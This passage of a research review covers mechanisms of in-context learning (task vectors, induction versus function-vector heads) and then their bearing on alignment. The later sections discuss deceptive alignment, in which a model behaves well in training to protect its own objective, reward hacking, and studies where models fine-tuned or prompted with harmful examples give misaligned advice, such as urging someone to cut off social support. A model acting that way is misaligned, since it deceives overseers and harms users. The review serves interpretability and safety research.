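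The failure is real, but the rank-one explanation can't be literally true of a language model. A rank-one matrix couldn't map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo unless the vectors for the two cities pointed along the same line, yet task vectors do well on capitals. The looser idea that a task vector acts like a single example fits better. The example "a → A" shows that the task is to capitalize, and the model can do the rest from pretraining, but no single example shows that the rule also applies in reverse. Dong and colleagues improved results slightly by giving the model more vectors. In LLaMA-13B with four examples, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67% normally, 70% with one vector at the last arrow, and 73% with a different vector at every arrow.

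Other tasks also seem to need more than one vector. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted task vectors from Google's Gemma 3 models at different points in the prompt. A probe could identify the task at most positions, but a vector that made the model do the task appeared almost only at the token just before an answer. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, these vectors improved with more examples. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, where the vectors recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy even with 32 examples. This may be because counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results.

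Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, found that fixed vectors also fall short on problems with several reasoning steps. They start from an exact description of what examples do to an attention head:

u = wu′ + b

Here u is the head's output with the examples, u′ is its output when it can't attend to them, w is the share of attention that stays on tokens outside the examples, and b is the information the head retrieves from the examples. Adding a fixed vector approximates only b. Xiong and colleagues averaged both w and b over several queries and applied the averages to new queries, so the change in the head's output still depended on the query through u′. This recovered more of the benefit of examples than fixed vectors did in nearly all their tests, which included school mathematics problems.

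### One concept in different prompt formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that a function vector depends on the format of the prompt as well as the concept. Todd and colleagues' results in ordinary text might instead suggest that the vector represents an abstract concept such as "opposite". The 2026 study tested seven concepts in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while vectors for different concepts in the same kind of prompt were much more alike.

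The researchers then looked for heads that represent concepts independently of format. They scored each head by whether its outputs were more similar for prompts with the same concept than for prompts with different concepts. They call the summed outputs of the highest-scoring heads a concept vector. These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the two sets were mostly different, and their top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models.

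Function vectors and concept vectors also had different effects. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with a few antonym examples followed by a few translations into French, then used the vectors to try to steer the model back towards antonyms. For "salty", a function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B. A function vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format begin with a bracket. The concept vector from multiple-choice prompts still raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 points.

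Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task that is already present but not to start one. The evidence therefore does not establish that they are the real mechanism of in-context learning. The heads that do start a task represent something closer to "antonym, in this format". This limits what a function vector can be said to represent, but it does not contradict the evidence that function-vector heads matter for few-shot accuracy.

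### Induction heads against function-vector heads

That evidence is in tension with Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for induction, using repeated random tokens, and for its causal effect, using Todd and colleagues' method. The top 2% on each score were mostly different heads, and in seven of the models there was no overlap. But the scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head scored higher for induction than 90 to 95% of the heads in its model, and a typical induction head did the same for causal effect.

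The correlation makes a simple ablation misleading. Removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that help carry the function vector, so a fall in accuracy could come from the loss of either role. Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they kept any that were in the top 2% for function vectors, and when they removed function-vector heads, they kept any in the top 2% for induction. They replaced the output of each removed head with its average and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. They also measured the token-loss difference on ordinary text.

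| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing top function-vector heads | About the same effect as removing random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Large fall | Smaller effect |

The two kinds of head thus rank in opposite order on the two measures. In the smallest model, they had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. As model size increased, the advantage of function-vector heads on few-shot accuracy grew, while the gap on the token-loss difference shrank. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. This is surprising given Olsson and colleagues' strong results in small models, though their clearest results came from models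 without MLPs and used a different ablation method.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven of the models, all from the Pythia family, through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

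Some function-vector heads start with high induction scores that fall during training. One proposed explanation is that induction may be a simple mechanism that helps a model learn a better one. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. A second possibility is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If so, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores should have done less harm than it did. Removing induction heads during training would be a better test, because it would show whether function-vector heads can form without them.

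### The earlier ablations

A year earlier, Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they didn't. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Without the top 1% of induction heads, about ten heads, accuracy fell to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When random heads were removed instead, accuracy was 85.9%.

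The effect also appeared in ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads took away 64% of the benefit of examples, compared with 12% for random heads.

Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On the letter-pair task, this reduced accuracy to 65.3%, almost as much as removing the heads did. They conclude that the heads matter because of their induction pattern.

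Yin and Steinhardt offer three reasons why earlier work found induction heads more important: it measured the token-loss difference, it studied small models, and it did not separate induction heads from function-vector heads. The first two do not apply to Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested, so the overlap between the two kinds of head is the remaining explanation. Yin and Steinhardt's results support it. When they ablated induction heads without excluding those that overlap with function-vector heads, they also found that induction heads mattered more than random ones.

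Crosbie and Shutova's blocked-attention experiment also can't distinguish induction heads from function-vector heads, although it seems to count against the task-vector view. Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. In Crosbie and Shutova's prompts, the answers follow colons, so an induction head at the final colon also attends to them. Blocking that attention would disable a head in either role.

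The reconciliation is plausible but incomplete. Yin and Steinhardt did not repeat their test on Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B, and the tasks also differ. In the letter-pair task, the correct label is already in the prompt, so copying can produce it, whereas tasks such as antonyms usually require a word that is not in the prompt. Excluding heads that do both jobs from both groups can also bias the comparison. If induction helps few-shot accuracy mainly through those heads, leaving them intact makes induction look less important than it is.

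The selection method also favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for improving answers to few-shot prompts, which is close to what the ablation then measures, but chose induction heads for their attention to random tokens. They used separate tasks for choosing heads and for most of the testing, but this doesn't remove the advantage. Their result is good evidence that strong induction behaviour alone does not make a head important for few-shot accuracy. It is weaker evidence that induction plays no part, especially since few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads appeared.

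### Several circuits in one small transformer

Both mechanisms can arise in the same architecture, as shown in small models trained on artificial data. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains, each with ten states. A model could predict the next state by estimating the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains, or by identifying which of the K chains produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities. Either method could use single states or pairs of neighbouring states, and they found a separate circuit for each of the four combinations.

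With pairs, the circuit that works on new chains is an induction head. The circuit that recalls known chains works differently. It turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ, averages these over the sequence, and combines the average with the current state sₙ:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

φ corresponds to Hendel and colleagues' task vector, and ψ to their rule-application step. When Gibson and colleagues patched φ from one chain's sequence into another's, the model predicted according to the first chain. Unlike the work on language models, their study explains how the vector forms and how the model uses it. The first layer encodes the pairs, attention in the second layer averages them, and the last MLP decodes the result. The vector mainly represents how probable each known chain is, which fits the Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

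The number of chains determined which circuit appeared. Below about 94, the models learned to recognize the chains and never formed an induction head. Above that number, an induction head formed first, and with enough training the recognition circuit replaced it. The researchers estimate that above roughly 7,000 chains the recognition circuit would never replace the induction head, because the model couldn't store all the chains. The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster, and it doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of the induction circuit.

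In the middle range, induction comes first and a task vector later, as in the Pythia models. But the resemblance may be superficial. In the small transformers, the later circuit makes the model worse on new chains, whereas few-shot accuracy in Pythia kept improving as function-vector heads developed. A task vector need not depend on memorization, however. Gibson and colleagues found that a simplified version of the recognition circuit could also predict new chains almost as well as an induction head, given a large enough vector and enough different chains.

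## What the findings mean for alignment

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some alignment researchers took the regression results as evidence that models can contain optimizers with objectives of their own. Others hoped that understanding in-context learning would help them anticipate unsafe behaviour, or that they could use a model's internal vectors to detect and correct it.

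### The worry about learned optimizers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. The definition concerns internal structure, so behaviour alone can't show whether a model is an optimizer.

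Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for those that do well on a base objective, such as low prediction error. If the resulting model is also an optimizer, it has a mesa-objective, which the programmers did not specify. Training favours any mesa-objective that gives good results on the training data, and some of these give bad results elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

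The most serious case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only to protect its own objective from change. The model must have an objective that extends across weight updates, some knowledge of the base objective and of being selected to pursue it, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might produce optimizers at all. Suppose that a task has N variants, each of which needs a different policy, and that training can supply a total optimization power P. Training can spend f(x) of this on building a model that does an amount x of optimization itself whenever it meets a variant, and spread the rest over all the variants. Each variant then receives

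(P − f(x))/N + x

As N grows, the first term shrinks, which favors doing more of the computation at inference time. This is only a toy model, but the regression experiments fit it. Every prompt in those experiments had a new rule, so N was practically unlimited, and the transformers learned a general procedure.

### What the trained transformers optimize

von Oswald and colleagues took the term from Hubinger and colleagues when they trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence. In their account, the model fits a temporary matrix Φ to the items s₁, …, sₜ seen so far by reducing

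Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

where i runs from 1 to t − 1. The base objective is the error in predicting the next item, and this inner objective is the same kind of error on items already in the context. Reducing the second is a good way to reduce the first. The inner objective also refers to nothing outside the sequence, and the model builds it afresh each time, so it doesn't extend across weight updates as deceptive alignment would require.

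von Oswald and colleagues found a mild version of the red-door problem. In the training sequences, each item helped to predict the next, so the models learned to pair each item with the one after it. The models were then given regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. They correctly paired each x with its y, but they also paired each y with the unrelated x that followed. This second pairing made their predictions worse, and the error rose briefly before it fell. Adding a specially trained separator token between examples helped considerably. The inner objective suited the training data but not the new data, which is the kind of mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues describe, though here it led only to poor predictions.

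Alignment researchers disagreed about whether such models count as optimizers. Commenting on an Alignment Forum post about the earlier regression work, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, the user davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another user, nostalgebraist, replied that the label "mesa-optimizer" is "vacuous" unless a system can adapt to a change of objective, because any program maximizes some function. The transformer's weights carry out the gradient step for squared error and contain no general procedure for minimizing a different loss.

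This objection has some force, because Hubinger and colleagues require an explicit objective, and in the construction the squared loss appears only in the derivation of the weights. But they don't require that the objective be replaceable, and most people would call a training program with one fixed loss an optimizer. For safety, the content of the objective matters more than whether the model is called an optimizer, and an objective about prediction error doesn't direct a model toward any outcome in the outside world.

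The evidence is also weakest for language models. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* concludes that the regression results don't show that GPT contains an accidental mesa-optimizer. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of mesa-optimizers either, and von Oswald and colleagues call their result a "concrete toy model". Hubinger and colleagues had already identified research on networks that learn how to learn as the closest existing work to mesa-optimization. The later experiments add a detailed mechanism and show that training on prediction alone can produce it, but they don't show that a language model has a mesa-objective that conflicts with its training.

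### Sudden changes and unexpected effects of the prompt

Olsson and colleagues also argue that in-context learning is worth studying because some abilities appear abruptly as models grow or train, and a dangerous one could do the same, leaving little time to prepare. They mention reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, as a safety problem that can emerge abruptly. As far as they knew, induction heads were the first case in which researchers could trace such a jump to a known circuit.

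The work on induction heads shows that a jump in ability can have an explanation, but it is far from providing a way to forecast one. Researchers could look for the circuit in larger models because they already knew it from two-layer models. Nobody has such a description of a dangerous ability that has not yet appeared. A warning based on one measure could also miss changes in another, since the token-loss difference levels off early in training while few-shot accuracy continues to rise.

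They also argue that in-context learning lets the prompt change a model's behaviour after training has ended, and that long contexts make the change harder to anticipate. Even if the prompt only brings out something the model has already learned, the resulting behaviour could be unwanted in the new situation.

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns from a narrow set of harmful examples and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues found that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights. Prompt examples can also make a model more willing to comply with harmful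 requests, but the test questions in these experiments are harmless.

Liu and colleagues tested whether reading harmful text is enough to make a model give misaligned answers. They put eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports in a prompt, followed by one of 64 general questions. The same advice appeared either as an assistant's answers in worked examples or as documents to consult. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the worked examples produced misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often, while the documents did so less than 1% of the time. When the question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model given worked examples recommended cutting off the person's social support. The gap remained when the researchers dropped every question close to finance, physical danger, medicine or crime.

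They then used only documents and varied both the advice and the instruction. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Advice in the documents | Instruction to continue in the same manner | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Yes | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Safe | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A prompt produces misaligned answers only if it contains harmful behaviour and presents it as something to continue. The effect varies greatly between models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show it. When told to continue, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35% of the time if the harmful financial advice appeared in its own earlier turns, but less than 2% of the time if a tool had returned the same text. A system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence reduced rates of 40 to 56% to zero.

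These results support Olsson and colleagues' warning about prompts, but they came from behavioural tests, and mechanistic research has not yet explained them. Perhaps worked examples create a task vector for something like "give reckless advice" and quoted documents do not. However, Liu and colleagues tried to steer the behaviour through internal representations and got a negative result, and they acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could also explain the pattern. None of the three accounts of in-context learning explains why Gemini is susceptible and Claude is not.

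### Reading and steering character traits

Function vectors suggest that one might find a vector for an unwanted trait and remove it. The best-known attempt is Anthropic's work on persona vectors by Chen and colleagues, which Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. A persona vector is a difference between a model's activations under two opposite system prompts:

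v(evil) = activations with an "evil" prompt − activations with a "kind" prompt

Chen and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on narrow data broadly shifts a model's persona, which could explain emergent misalignment. If so, developers could monitor or counteract these shifts.

Persona vectors resemble function vectors but rest on different evidence. Todd and colleagues built function vectors from attention heads with a tested causal effect, whereas the persona method compares whole activations without needing to identify any heads. It belongs with contrastive steering, a separate line of work that derives a direction from opposite prompts or answers. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses Todd and colleagues' procedure to steer models towards tasks, not character traits. The success of function vectors therefore makes trait vectors more plausible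 without showing that they work.

Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed very similar "misalignment directions", mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues later found that this similarity depends on the format of the data. In Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment, while removing that model's own direction reduced it. Function vectors depend on format in a similar way, so a vector may be much less general than its label.

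Li and colleagues also dispute that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona. Their fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to questions that were further from the training data, as measured in the original model's activations (average rank correlation −0.73). Models given a persona in the prompt showed no such trend.

An experiment by Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, is closer in method to the work on function vectors. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. For each copy, they found a direction v that separated misaligned from aligned answers. They then patched one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and scored the head by

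R = cos(h′, v) − cos(h, v)

where h and h′ are the original model's activations before and after patching. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Finally, they let each fine-tuned model answer questions with its own top five heads restored to their original outputs. As a control, they restored random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no heads restored | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
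|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. This is good causal evidence that the heads contribute to misalignment, but it comes from nine questions and one small model, and some misalignment remained. It also concerns fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether harmful examples in a prompt act through the same heads.

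### How the choice of test can reverse a conclusion

A developer who tries to disable a dangerous ability by removing the attention heads behind it could remove the wrong ones, as the dispute over induction heads shows. Induction heads matter more for the token-loss difference and function-vector heads for few-shot accuracy, so a developer who checked only the first measure could leave the ability largely intact. Correlations between components can also make it hard to tell which heads matter. Induction heads had seemed essential to few-shot accuracy until Yin and Steinhardt accounted for their overlap with function-vector heads.

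The same problems could affect safety research. Haseeb and Tahir note that which components a search finds can depend on the metric and the intervention, and that the direction they identify may partly reflect the content or style of the answers. They reduce the first risk by testing the heads on freely generated answers, which they did not use to select the heads. Comparing the heads with random ones does less to rule out an effect of content or style, because it shows that the chosen heads are unusual but not which of their functions matters. A stricter test would compare them with heads that affect style or advice-giving but not misalignment, much as Yin and Steinhardt separated two overlapping groups of heads.

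Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They argue that behavioural safeguards are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, which is a strong reason to study a model's internals. But they consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss. They propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. Trusting a universal misalignment direction would carry that risk, since removing the wrong direction made Li and colleagues' medical model more misaligned.
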